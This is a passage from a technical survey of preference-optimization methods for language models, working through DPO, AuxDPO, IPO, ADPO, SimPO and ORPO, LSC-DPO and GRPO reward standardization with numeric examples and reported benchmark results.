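No value of $b$ fits all three. If most of the data compare D with F, DPO makes $b$ positive, which raises D, the second-best response, and lowers E, the best. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the exact solution for any mix of comparisons. These are the results at β = 1:

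| Comparisons (D–E : D–F : E–F) | b | P(D) | P(E) | P(F) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| 100 : 1 : 1 | −0.50 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| 1 : 100 : 1 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 1.85 |
| 1 : 1 : 100 | −1.90 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 2.73 |
| Two-stage RLHF with the true reward | −1.00 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

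The probability of the best response ranges from 0.10 to 0.85, although the annotators are the same in every row. The reversal occurs when the number of D–F comparisons exceeds twice the number of D–E comparisons plus 1.65 times the number of E–F comparisons. If D–E and E–F comparisons are equally common, the reversal needs only 3.7 times as many D–F comparisons as either of the other pairs, not 100 times as many.

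Two-stage RLHF with the true reward can't end with a lower average reward than the reference model, because the policy class includes the reference model, whose KL penalty is zero. DPO did end with a lower average reward in the fourth row. D and E move in opposite directions, both the wrong way, whereas in likelihood displacement both responses become less likely.

### AuxDPO

The proposed fix, AuxDPO, lets the loss fit differences in reward that the policy can't express. It adds a trainable offset δ to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset:

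$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta + \delta_w - \delta_l\big).$$

Unrestricted offsets could fit the labels without changing the policy. Gopalan and colleagues therefore restrict them to reward changes that would not alter the first RLHF step away from the reference model. This requires the average of $\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over prompts and the reference model's responses to be zero. The practical version for large models replaces this requirement with a penalty.

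In the example, the gradients of the three log-probabilities at θ = 0 are 1, −1 and 0, so D and E must have the same offset. With an offset of 1.5 for both and none for F, $b$ = −0.5 fits all three comparisons exactly, so the answer no longer depends on how often each pair appears. At β = 1, the average reward is 2.20, still below the 2.42 of two-stage RLHF, because the derivation is accurate only for small moves away from the reference model. At β = 10, two-stage RLHF has $b$ = −0.53, close to AuxDPO's value.

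Gopalan and colleagues tested the method on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on either UltraFeedback or 80% of MMLU-Pro. Their comparison included DPOP, a DPO variant that discourages lowering the chosen response's probability.

| Training data | Before training | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.37% | 27.06% | 31.73% | 32.64% | 39.26% |
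| MMLU-Pro | 25.37% | 46.60% | 47.17% | 48.25% | 51.95% |

AuxDPO also did best in 11 of 12 comparisons across three models, measured by how often the model scored the chosen response above the rejected one. Its advantage was larger when training updated only the last block of the network or a small adapter, as the theory predicts for a more restricted policy.

It is less clear that misspecification explains the gains from full fine-tuning. The model has 8 billion parameters and UltraFeedback has only tens of thousands of pairs, so the gradients of the sampled responses are usually linearly independent. The policy can then fit the observed pairs without offsets, at least for small changes. In that case, the exact restriction would force every offset to zero, and AuxDPO would reduce to DPO. The penalty allows nonzero offsets, which may help for another reason, such as reducing the pressure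 to fit noisy labels. The main comparisons also leave out two-stage RLHF, the method AuxDPO is supposed to match.

### Limits from the training procedure

Even if a network can represent every policy, training doesn't reach all of them. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that the derivations of DPO and IPO start from the solution of an unconstrained problem, whereas real training has early stopping, weight decay, dropout and limited numerical precision. For example, one epoch at a fixed learning rate can only reach policies within a limited number of gradient steps. The set of reachable policies plays the same role as Π in the projection above, so the learning rate can affect which reward DPO represents.

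*Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* (AISTATS 2025) argues that such constraints undermine the interpretation of DPO as RLHF with an optimal reward. It rederives the DPO loss from a Gaussian estimation problem, and this derivation remains valid under constraints. This gives the loss another justification but does not restore the equivalence with RLHF. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* acknowledges that the Gaussian assumption is not meant literally, since preference labels are binary.

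### Rewards for partial responses

A language model chooses one token at a time, whereas the theorem assigns a reward only to the complete response. Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, assign a reward to every prefix, that is, to the response up to each token. They treat two prefix rewards as equivalent if

$$r'(x,y_{\le i}) = r(x,y_{\le i}) + f(x,y_{<i}).$$

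The shift can now depend on the earlier tokens as well as the prompt, but not on the token being chosen. Each class again contains exactly one log-ratio reward, $\beta\log\big(\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\big)$. The proof is the same as before, except that each prefix has its own normalizing constant.

The resulting method, ADPO, cuts both responses into the same number of segments, applies the logistic loss to each pair of segments, and adds up the losses. With a single segment, it is DPO. Suppose there are two segments and β = 1. If the chosen response's log-ratio exceeds the rejected one's by 3 in the first segment and by −1 in the second, the DPO loss is 0.127, the same as if the margin were 1 in each. The ADPO loss is 1.36 with the uneven margins and 0.63 with the even ones. ADPO lacks DPO's invariance to moving log-ratio between segments of a response.

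Unlike rewards in the original equivalence class, rewards in the wider class can give different preference probabilities. A shift that depends only on the prompt cancels between two responses, but a shift that depends on the prefix may not, because two responses usually have different prefixes after the first token. Suppose their second tokens have equal rewards, so that each is preferred with probability 50%. Adding 2 to the reward of every continuation of one prefix raises the probability for that continuation to 88%, although the old and new rewards are equivalent by the definition above. Oi and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by defining the loss on the log-ratio reward from the start, which drops the normalizing constants by choice instead of relying on them to cancel.

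Equivalent prefix rewards can also lead to different optimal policies for complete responses. Suppose the first token is *a* or *b* with equal probability under the reference model, and every response that begins with *a* earns a reward of 1. If the reward is recorded at the second token, it is the same for every continuation of *a*, so it is equivalent to zero in the prefix-wise class and the corresponding policy is the reference model. But at β = 1, the optimal policy for complete responses starts 73% of them with *a*. Recording the same reward at the first token gives this policy. Every reward can be divided among the tokens in a way that gives the optimal policy, because any distribution over sequences can be written as a product of next-token probabilities, but an arbitrary division may not give it.

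With 256 segments, ADPO raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 64.37% to 68.08%. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, its length-controlled win rate was 45.8%, compared with 40.3% for DPO and 44.7% for SimPO. The standard errors were about 0.8 points, so the advantage over SimPO could be noise. These gains are evidence for comparing responses in smaller pieces, whether or not one accepts the wider equivalence class.

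### Opal's canonical form

So far, the question has been whether two procedures for the same loss find the same policy. Gaikwad's procedure, Opal, compares the losses themselves. It describes each one as a base score, such as the log-probability of a response, followed by three operations on the margin $\Delta(y,z)$ between two responses:

- **Add** changes the margin by $\phi(y)-\phi(z)$ for some score φ.
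- **Reweight** multiplies the margin by a positive weight.
- **Link** applies a function to the result.

DPO starts from the policy's log-probabilities, adds the reference model's with a minus sign, multiplies by β, and applies the logistic loss.

Opal can reduce a loss to a canonical form under three conditions: the margin must be a difference between two scores, the weight may depend on the prompt but not on the pair, and the link function must be strictly monotone. Opal then merges successive operations of the same kind and shifts the merged scores to sum to zero for each prompt, which removes the remaining freedom to add a constant. It labels the result with a hash and treats losses with the same hash as equivalent.

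The first condition has a simple test. For any three responses, add the margins around a cycle:

$$\Delta(a,b)+\Delta(b,c)+\Delta(c,a).$$

If the margins are score differences, they sum to zero because each score is added once and subtracted once. For example, scores can produce margins of 2, 1 and −3, but not 2, 1 and −2, which sum to 1.

In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) apply this test to annotators' preferences, using log-odds as the margins. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 73% of the time. The order is consistent, but the log-odds around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A are 1, 1 and −1, which sum to 1. For a Bradley-Terry model to match the first two preferences, A would have to beat C 88% of the time. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives 66% for the two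 adjacent pairs and 80% for A against C. Wills and colleagues prove that the average squared cycle sum is zero exactly when a Bradley-Terry model fits. When it isn't zero, a larger network can't remove the resulting error, though it can remove the kind that Gopalan and colleagues study.

Of the 33 methods that Gaikwad examined, 25 reduced to 14 distinct canonical forms. GRPO, RLOO, KTO, WPO and BCO failed the condition on weights. In GRPO, for instance, the margin between two responses depends on which other responses are in the group. The remaining three, RTO, PPO-based RLHF and ReMax, work on tokens or whole trajectories and fall outside the framework.

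### SimPO and ORPO under one hash

SimPO and ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) receive the same hash, and neither has a reference model. In the form that Meng and colleagues give, ORPO exponentiates SimPO's score, the average log-probability per token, to get a probability $p$, then scores the response by its log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. The table applies both scores to the pair from the first section, and then to the same pair after both averages rise by 1. It shows the SimPO margin before multiplication by β and without a target margin.

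| Average for chosen | Average for rejected | SimPO margin | ORPO margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −1.2 | −0.30 | −0.41 |
| −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.30 | −1.08 |

The two margins always have the same sign, because log-odds rise whenever the average log-probability rises. The two methods therefore order any set of responses the same way. This agreement depends on ORPO's use of averages. If ORPO used the probabilities of whole responses instead, its margin for the original pair would be about 42, in favor of the chosen response.

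The equivalence fails in any stronger sense. Shifting the two averages by the same amount leaves the SimPO margin unchanged but changes the ORPO margin. No link function can fix this, because it would have to map the same SimPO margin of −0.30 to two ORPO margins, −0.41 and −1.08. The canonical scores also differ by Opal's own definition. The error is in Gaikwad's proof, which assumes that scores with the same order must be equal once centered. The scores 1, 0, −1 and 3, −1, −2 have the same order and both sum to zero, but they are not equal.

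The difference affects training. For the original pair, SimPO pushes the chosen log-probability up 3 times as strongly as it pushes the rejected one down, because the chosen response is one third as long. For ORPO's log-odds term, the ratio is 2.7, and it falls to 1.4 after both responses' average log-probabilities rise by 1. The optima can differ too, although Gaikwad holds that equivalent methods share the same optimum even when their gradients differ. Suppose annotators prefer the chosen response 73% of the time and the rejected response's average stays at −1.2. At β = 1, SimPO's loss is lowest when the chosen response's average is −0.20, and ORPO's log-odds term is lowest when it is −0.62. ORPO's full loss also has a separate term that raises the chosen response's likelihood, so its optimum is above −0.62, by an amount that depends on that term's weight.

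## Rescaling the reward and the coefficient β in DPO and IPO

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant changes the optimal policy unless the weight on the KL penalty is multiplied by the same constant. DPO has no separate reward to rescale, only the coefficient β, which combines the KL weight with the noisiness of the annotators. β also multiplies the gradient of the loss, so changing it affects both how fast a model learns and what it would eventually learn.

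### Scaling the reward and the KL weight together

The optimal policy weights the reference model by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so it depends on the reward and β only through their ratio. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, proves an affine-invariance lemma that also allows a reward shift. For any positive number $a$ and any function $b(x)$ of the prompt,

$$\pi_{ar+b,\;a\beta} = \pi_{r,\;\beta},$$

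where the subscripts give the reward and the KL weight. In the KL case, the new exponent is $r/\beta + b(x)/(a\beta)$, and the second term cancels like any other reward shift. The lemma also covers a wider family of divergences.

Take again the three responses with equal reference probabilities and rewards of 1, −1 and 0.

| Rewards of A, B, C | β | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
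| 1, −1, 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 2, −2, 0 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| 2, −2, 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 7, 3, 5 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

A developer can instead limit the KL divergence and let β adjust. With a limit of 0.27, doubling the rewards raises β from 1 to 2 and leaves the policy unchanged. Kallus uses such a limit, which makes the optimal policy invariant to the scale of the reward. The limit must be low enough to rule out always choosing the best response, which in this example would give a KL divergence of log 3, or about 1.10.

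### Reward differences relative to noise

The usual Bradley-Terry model fixes the units of reward by setting a noise scale $s$ to 1. With $s$ written explicitly, the probability of preferring the chosen response is $\sigma((r_w - r_l)/s)$. A reward difference of 1 with $s = 1$ gives a probability of 73%, and so does a difference of 2 with $s = 2$. Comparisons therefore determine reward differences only relative to the noise scale.

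Kruzhilov carries the noise scale s through the derivation of DPO. If λ is the KL weight in RLHF, the optimal policy satisfies $r_w - r_l = \lambda\Delta$, so the preference probability is $\sigma(\lambda\Delta/s)$ and DPO's coefficient is β = λ/s. Doubling β could mean doubling the KL weight or halving the noise scale, and one cannot tell which from the preference data. Using a single β also assumes the same noise scale for every prompt.

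Kallus drops the assumption that the noise is logistic and allows any increasing link function, so the unknown scale becomes part of the unknown link. Comparisons among three or more responses can still determine the rewards up to a shift and a positive factor, because reward differences must add up: (A − C) = (A − B) + (B − C). If the differences cover a wide enough range, the only increasing function that preserves all these sums is multiplication by a constant. That constant doesn't matter under a fixed KL budget, so Kallus's approach learns the scores first and sets their scale afterwards.

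### When one response always wins

Suppose annotators prefer the chosen response with probability $p$. The expected DPO loss on that pair is lowest where σ(βΔ) = $p$, at a margin of

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

As $p$ approaches 1, this margin grows without limit. A larger β slows the growth, but at $p = 1$ no β gives a finite optimum. Lowering the probability of the rejected response relative to the chosen one always reduces the loss further, however strong a KL penalty β was meant to represent.

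This is the usual situation because many datasets contain a single label per pair, so the observed win rate is 100%. Tang and colleagues compare it to logistic regression on separable data, where the classifier can always lower its loss by making its predictions more extreme. Two-stage RLHF fits its reward model with the same logistic loss, so in principle it has the same problem. But *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) recounts an argument that the learned reward model is an important source of regularization in practice, and that DPO loses this regularization by removing the reward model.

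### IPO's finite target

IPO was the response to this problem. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, start from a more general objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here μ is a fixed distribution that supplies the competing responses, and Ψ is a non-decreasing function. If Ψ gives the log-odds of the preference probability and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the objective equals the RLHF objective up to a constant. Log-odds go to infinity as a preference becomes certain, so IPO's use of the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1, keeps the preference term bounded. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) explains that an unbounded implicit reward, unlike a bounded preference,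 can dominate the KL term.

The optimal IPO policy is proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[p(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]\right),$$

and the corresponding loss on a labeled pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

To see where the target comes from, suppose μ contains only two responses, equally often, and one always wins. Counting a comparison with itself as half a win, the winner has an average win rate of 75% and the loser 25%. The difference is 1/2, and dividing by β gives a margin of 1/(2β). If the winner wins only a fraction $p$ of the time, the optimum is (2$p$ − 1)/(2β). At β = 0.1, the best margins are:

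| Win rate of the chosen response | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 9.9 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 22 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no finite optimum | 5.0 |

The pair from the first section had a margin of 4, which IPO would still raise. After the rejected response grew to 120 tokens, the margin was 6, and IPO would lower it while DPO would keep raising it.

One drawback of a finite target is that it is relative to the reference model, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out. If the reference model's log-probability is 8 higher for the rejected response than for the chosen one and the target margin is 5, the IPO loss reaches zero while the policy still favors the rejected response by 3. The IPO loss, like DPO's, also does not change when both log-probabilities shift by the same amount. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization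 with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that the loss limits the ratio between the two probabilities but does not keep either one close to its reference value.

The result also depends on which responses annotators compare. Suppose people prefer A to B and A to C 51% of the time each, and B to C 90% of the time. If all three responses are equally common in μ, their average win rates are 51%, 63% and 36%. With equal reference probabilities, IPO then ranks B first even though A beats it. A comes first only if C makes up less than 2.5% of the sampled responses. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that no fixed sampling distribution avoids this problem for all possible preferences, although one exists for any particular set of preferences with an overall winner. IPO always preserves the order of Bradley-Terry preferences, but the margins still depend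 on the sampling.

Evidence that IPO produces better language models is weaker than the theoretical case for it. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes a synthetic experiment with a few fixed options in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not. On a real summarization task, Tang and colleagues found that the losses performed similarly once β was tuned for each one. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) compared IPO and DPO on AlpacaEval 2. IPO's length-controlled win rate was 8.6% with Llama-3-8B, against 19.2% for DPO, and 14.9% with Qwen3-8B, against 17.2% for DPO.

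The meaning of IPO's coefficient also varies between papers. When the coefficient is 0.1, the loss above has a target of 5, but Tang and colleagues write the loss as (βΔ − 1)², which has a target of 10. In Chen, He and colleagues' version, the coefficient is the inverse of the KL weight, so the target is 0.05. The survey's form, (βΔ − 1/2)², has the same target as the original, but its derivative with respect to Δ at the start of training is −0.1 instead of −10. With a fixed learning rate, lowering β makes the first update larger under the original form and smaller under the survey's.

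### Where DPO training stops

DPO also has a factor of β in its gradient. Differentiating the loss, which is $\log(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$, with respect to the margin gives

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial\Delta} = -\beta\,\frac{e^{-\beta\Delta}}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to Δ is −βσ(−βΔ). The sigmoid shrinks as the pair becomes better separated, while the factor β scales the derivative from the first step, when Δ = 0 and the derivative is −β/2. Kruzhilov measured the initial gradients of DPO runs and found them proportional to β to within about 2% over a 20-fold range of β.

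To predict how far training gets, Kruzhilov assumes that progress on a pair effectively stops when the size of this derivative falls to some tolerance τ. The tolerance stands for everything that ends a real run: noise in the gradients, a decaying learning rate and a limited number of steps. Setting βσ(−βΔ) equal to τ gives $1 + e^{\beta\Delta} = \beta/\tau$, so the stopping margin is

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right), \qquad \beta > 2\tau.$$

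If β is 2τ or less, the derivative is at or below the tolerance when training starts, and the model predicts no movement. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above it, the margin rises with β and then falls. With $v$ = β/τ − 1, setting the derivative of Δ* to zero gives $\log v = 1 + 1/v$, so $v$ ≈ 3.59 and the margin peaks at β ≈ 4.6τ.

Take τ = 0.0006. The dead zone ends at β = 0.0012 and the peak is near 0.0028.

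- At β = 0.001, the initial derivative is 0.0005, below the tolerance, so the predicted margin is 0.
- At β = 0.002, β/τ − 1 is 2.33, its logarithm is 0.85, and the predicted margin is 424.
- At β = 0.01, β/τ − 1 is 15.7, its logarithm is 2.75, and the predicted margin is 275.

Kruzhilov tested the prediction by training Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3, a dataset with about 36,000 training pairs. Each run lasted six epochs and used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with the same learning rate for every β. The measured margins in the table are averages over validation pairs.

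| β | Predicted margin | Measured mean margin | Measured KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.003 | 462 | 152 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 105 | 29 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 29 | 15 | 0.02 |

As β falls from 0.2 to about 0.003, the policy moves further from the reference model, as the usual reading of β as a KL weight implies. Below the peak, lowering β has the opposite effect. The predicted margin at β = 0.002 is 1.5 times the one at 0.01, and the measured ratio is 1.6. The predicted margins themselves are much too high, but this is less of a problem because the formula describes a single pair at its limit, not an average over pairs. Kruzhilov chose τ from the location of the peak in the same sweep, so only the rest of the curve tests the formula.

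The dead zone is the weakest part of the model. At β = 0.001, the policy still moved substantially, with a KL divergence of 0.35 per token, and Kruzhilov acknowledges that the zone isn't absolute. Slow progress may be a simpler explanation than stalling. One SGD step with learning rate η raises a pair's margin by about $\eta g^2\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, where $g$ is the length of the margin's gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Kruzhilov reports a starting value of about 250 for $g$, computed from the average gradient over a batch, and learning rates that add up to 0.91 over the run. At β = 0.001, if training never slowed down, the margin would reach 0.91 × 250² × 0.0005, or about 28, which matches the sweep. For β = 0.0005, the same calculation gives 14, against a measured 16. The estimate is rough because $g$ changes during training, but it suggests that the margin would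 have kept growing in a longer run.

### Equal losses with different KL divergences

The DPO loss depends on β and the margin only through their product. A margin of 100 at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 at β = 0.02 therefore both give a loss of 0.313, although the first policy has separated the responses twice as far relative to the reference policy.

This is why the two UltraFeedback runs from the first section, which had the same ηβ, had nearly the same loss curve. At first, when σ(−βΔ) was close to one half in both runs, the margins grew at about the same rate, so the run with the larger β had the larger βΔ and the lower loss. After half an epoch, the validation loss was 0.566 at β = 0.02 and 0.573 at β = 0.01. But the sigmoid factor shrank sooner in the run with the larger β, so its margins grew more slowly and the other run caught up. After six epochs, the loss was 0.522 at β = 0.02 and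 0.521 at β = 0.01, while the KL divergence per token was 0.28 and 0.81, respectively.

The hidden difference greatly affected model quality. On AlpacaEval 2, with Qwen2.5-14B as the judge, the length-controlled win rate was 62.4% at β = 0.02 and 48.6% at β = 0.01. The policy that stayed closer to the reference did better, but a developer could not have seen this from the training or validation loss.

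Matching ηβ does not always make the curves coincide. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, with β values of 0.005 and 0.015, the validation losses differed by up to 0.03 early in training. On HelpSteer3, with β values of 0.05 and 0.1, the losses stayed within 0.003 of each other, but the final KL divergences differed by a factor of 10. To compare runs across a sweep, Kruzhilov computes a logistic loss on the policy's own log-probability gap, with β set to 1 for every run.

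### The centered softplus loss

Kruzhilov's remedy is the division by β from the first section, after subtracting the loss's starting value, log 2:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{norm}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}{2}, \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{norm}}}{\partial\Delta} = -\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

The name comes from softplus, log(1 + $e^t$). The optimum is unchanged, but the initial derivative is now −1/2 for every β. β still determines how large the margin must be before the gradient becomes small. With a fixed tolerance, the stopping margin is proportional to 1/β, so there is no dead zone or peak, and a smaller β always gives a larger margin.

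The new loss also has different values for runs that the old loss could not distinguish. A margin of 100 at β = 0.01 gives a loss of −38, while a margin of 50 at β = 0.02 gives −19. In a three-epoch version of the UltraFeedback comparison, the final training losses were −17.5 and −9.0, and their ratio is close to the predicted value of 2.

As β approaches zero, the loss becomes linear, −Δ/2. Its gradient does not shrink even for pairs the model already separates well, which worsens the problem of unbounded margins. Kruzhilov found training at β = 0 less stable than at any positive value. A very large β gives a hinge loss that is zero for every pair with a positive margin.

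With SGD, the centered loss should produce the same models as DPO at a learning rate β times as large, and the experimental results are consistent with this. On UltraFeedback, at two values of β, the length-controlled win rates were 49.4% and 63.4% with the centered loss and 48.6% and 62.4% with standard DPO. On HelpSteer3, over eight pairs of runs, they were 55.5% with the centered loss and 54.7% with standard DPO, and none of the reported benchmark differences was statistically significant. The advantage of the centered loss is that a developer can change β without also changing the step size. Kruzhilov doesn't claim that it trains better models than well-tuned DPO.

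### Retuning the learning rate and using AdamW

Developers already tune the learning rate, and Kruzhilov largely accepts that doing so for each β compensates for the factor in the gradient. The problem arises in sweeps that vary β with the learning rate fixed, because they also change the scale of the gradient.

AdamW makes the adjustment automatically. It divides a running average of each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ are these two quantities with the factor β taken out, the update, leaving aside weight decay, is

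$$-\eta\,\frac{\beta m}{\beta\sqrt{v}+\epsilon},$$

where ε is a small constant, $10^{-8}$ by default in PyTorch, that prevents division by zero. β cancels unless $\beta\sqrt{v}$ is as small as ε. For Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, Kruzhilov estimates that ε halves the update at a β of about $6.5\times10^{-7}$ at the start of training and $4.4\times10^{-8}$ at the end. Runs with AdamW at β = $10^{-6}$ or below did stay close to the reference model, but the usual values are between 0.01 and 0.2.

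At ordinary settings, the dead zone is mainly a concern for plain SGD. The ambiguity in the loss remains with any optimizer, because it comes from the loss formula and not from the updates. Picking β by comparing DPO validation losses is therefore as much a mistake with AdamW as with SGD.

### LSC-DPO's changing coefficient

Kruzhilov keeps β fixed and removes it from the step size. Qu and colleagues keep the standard DPO loss and change β during training. They call the factor σ(−βΔ) the learning signal and try to stop it from fading as margins grow. Their method, LSC-DPO (Learning-Signal-Controlled DPO), chooses a target $z^*$ for the scaled margin βΔ. After each batch, with $m_k$ as the average margin, it updates the coefficient by

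$$\beta_{k+1} = \beta_k\exp\big(-\kappa(\beta_k m_k - z^*)\big),$$

where κ sets the speed of adjustment. If the scaled margin is above the target, β falls, and if it is below, β rises. For a steady positive margin, β settles at $z^*/m_k$, provided that it starts nearby and $\kappa z^*$ is between 0 and 2. With a target of 0.4, an average margin of 4 gives β = 0.1, and a margin of 8 gives β = 0.05. Doubling every margin therefore halves β and leaves the loss unchanged, a scale invariance similar in spirit to GRPO's division of rewards by their spread within a group.

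LSC-DPO can have a higher learning signal than DPO but a smaller gradient. At a margin of 8, DPO with β = 0.1 has a derivative of 0.1 × σ(−0.8), or 0.031, while LSC-DPO with β = 0.05 has a derivative of 0.05 × σ(−0.4), or 0.020. Qu and colleagues also measured a smaller average gradient norm with LSC-DPO (73) than with DPO (90) once the controller was active.

An adaptive optimizer mostly cancels the overall scale of the gradient, so the lower β matters more for its effect on the relative weights of the pairs. Suppose a batch contains one pair with a margin of 0 and another with a margin of 16. At β = 0.1, the first pair has 3 times the weight of the second. At β = 0.05, the ratio is only 1.6, so pairs that the model already separates well keep more of their influence on training.

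As the margins grow, the controller lowers β, which delays when the loss flattens. This is the opposite of IPO's solution for one-sided data. Under plain gradient descent with a constant $g$, the margin on a pair that always has the same winner grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps in DPO, but with the square root of that number in LSC-DPO, because LSC-DPO's derivative falls only in proportion to 1/Δ. Only the length of the run limits how far the policy moves.

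In Qu and colleagues' experiments, the method nevertheless did better than the alternatives. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 22.7% with Llama-3-8B and 22.1% with Qwen3-8B, which is 3.5 and 4.9 points higher than DPO. Linear, exponential and cosine schedules for β, set in advance, reached 19.1% to 20.3% with Llama-3-8B, which suggests that responding to the margins helps. A more direct test would be to replay the β values from a controlled run in a new run, since this would keep the same β values over training but remove the feedback.

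The starting value of β still matters, because runs that end with similar learning signals can differ early on. Qu and colleagues therefore adjust the target to compensate for this, and report that performance then varies much less between starting values.

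## Dividing rewards by their spread in GRPO

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation before training on them, which removes the reward's scale. Doubling every reward therefore has no effect in GRPO, whereas in the earlier example with three responses it moved the optimal policy further from the reference model unless β doubled too. The division also changes how much each prompt counts in training, and researchers disagree about whether that is a flaw.

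### The standardized advantage

For each prompt, the policy generates a group of $G$ responses, and a reward model or an automatic checker gives them rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$. The advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac1G\sum_j R_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac1G\sum_j (R_j-\mu)^2}.$$

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

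Suppose we replace every reward $R_i$ by $aR_i+b$, with $a$ positive. The mean becomes $a\mu+b$, so each deviation from the mean becomes $a(R_i-\mu)$, and the standard deviation becomes $a\sigma$. Dividing the deviation by the standard deviation cancels $a$, so the advantages stay the same. This holds even if $a$ and $b$ differ from prompt to prompt.

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation σ lets a developer multiply scores between 0 and 1 by 100 without adjusting the learning rate or the KL weight. Most code adds a small constant ε to σ to avoid dividing by zero, so the invariance to rescaling holds only while σ is much larger than ε.

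### Small and large differences in reward

In a group of two with unequal rewards, each reward lies exactly one standard deviation from the mean, so the advantages are always +1 and −1 and show only which reward was larger. This holds for rewards of 1 and 0, where the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, and for rewards of 0.51 and 0.50, where the mean is 0.505 and the standard deviation is 0.005. In larger groups, the advantages preserve the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards but not their absolute sizes. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Both have advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

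A trivial difference therefore counts as much as a large one, even if it is mostly noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each score as true quality plus random error. If the responses to a prompt are about equally good, most of the spread is error, and the division enlarges it to the size of a real difference. In the paper's experiments with a reward model trained on pairwise preferences, removing the division improved the quality and diversity of the responses. Removing it had little effect when the rewards were sparse and noise-free.

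The division can also cancel a coefficient that a developer chose. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) subtracts a length penalty of at most α from the reward of a correct answer. If every answer in a group is correct and the penalties are spread evenly between 0 and α, the mean reward is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12. The shortest answer then has an advantage of √3 for any α, so a small α penalizes length as strongly as a large one. In the paper's test, standardizing the advantages quickly reduced both the length of the responses and their accuracy. Matrenok and colleagues show that standardization similarly cancels a multiplier that gives hard prompts larger rewards, so they apply the multiplier to the standardized advantages instead.

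When outcomes are random, losing the size of the reward differences can change which response is best on average. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the model samples two forecasts, 80% and 90%. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the outcome. If the event happens, the 90% forecast scores 0.12 higher than the other, and if it doesn't, it scores 0.69 lower. On average it scores 0.04 lower, as it should, since 80% is correct. After standardization in a group of two, its advantage is +1 four times out of five and −1 otherwise, an average of +0.6, so training favors the overconfident forecast. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) finds this bias toward overconfidence in GRPO and shows that the advantage estimates are approximately unbiased without the division.

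### Groups with equal rewards

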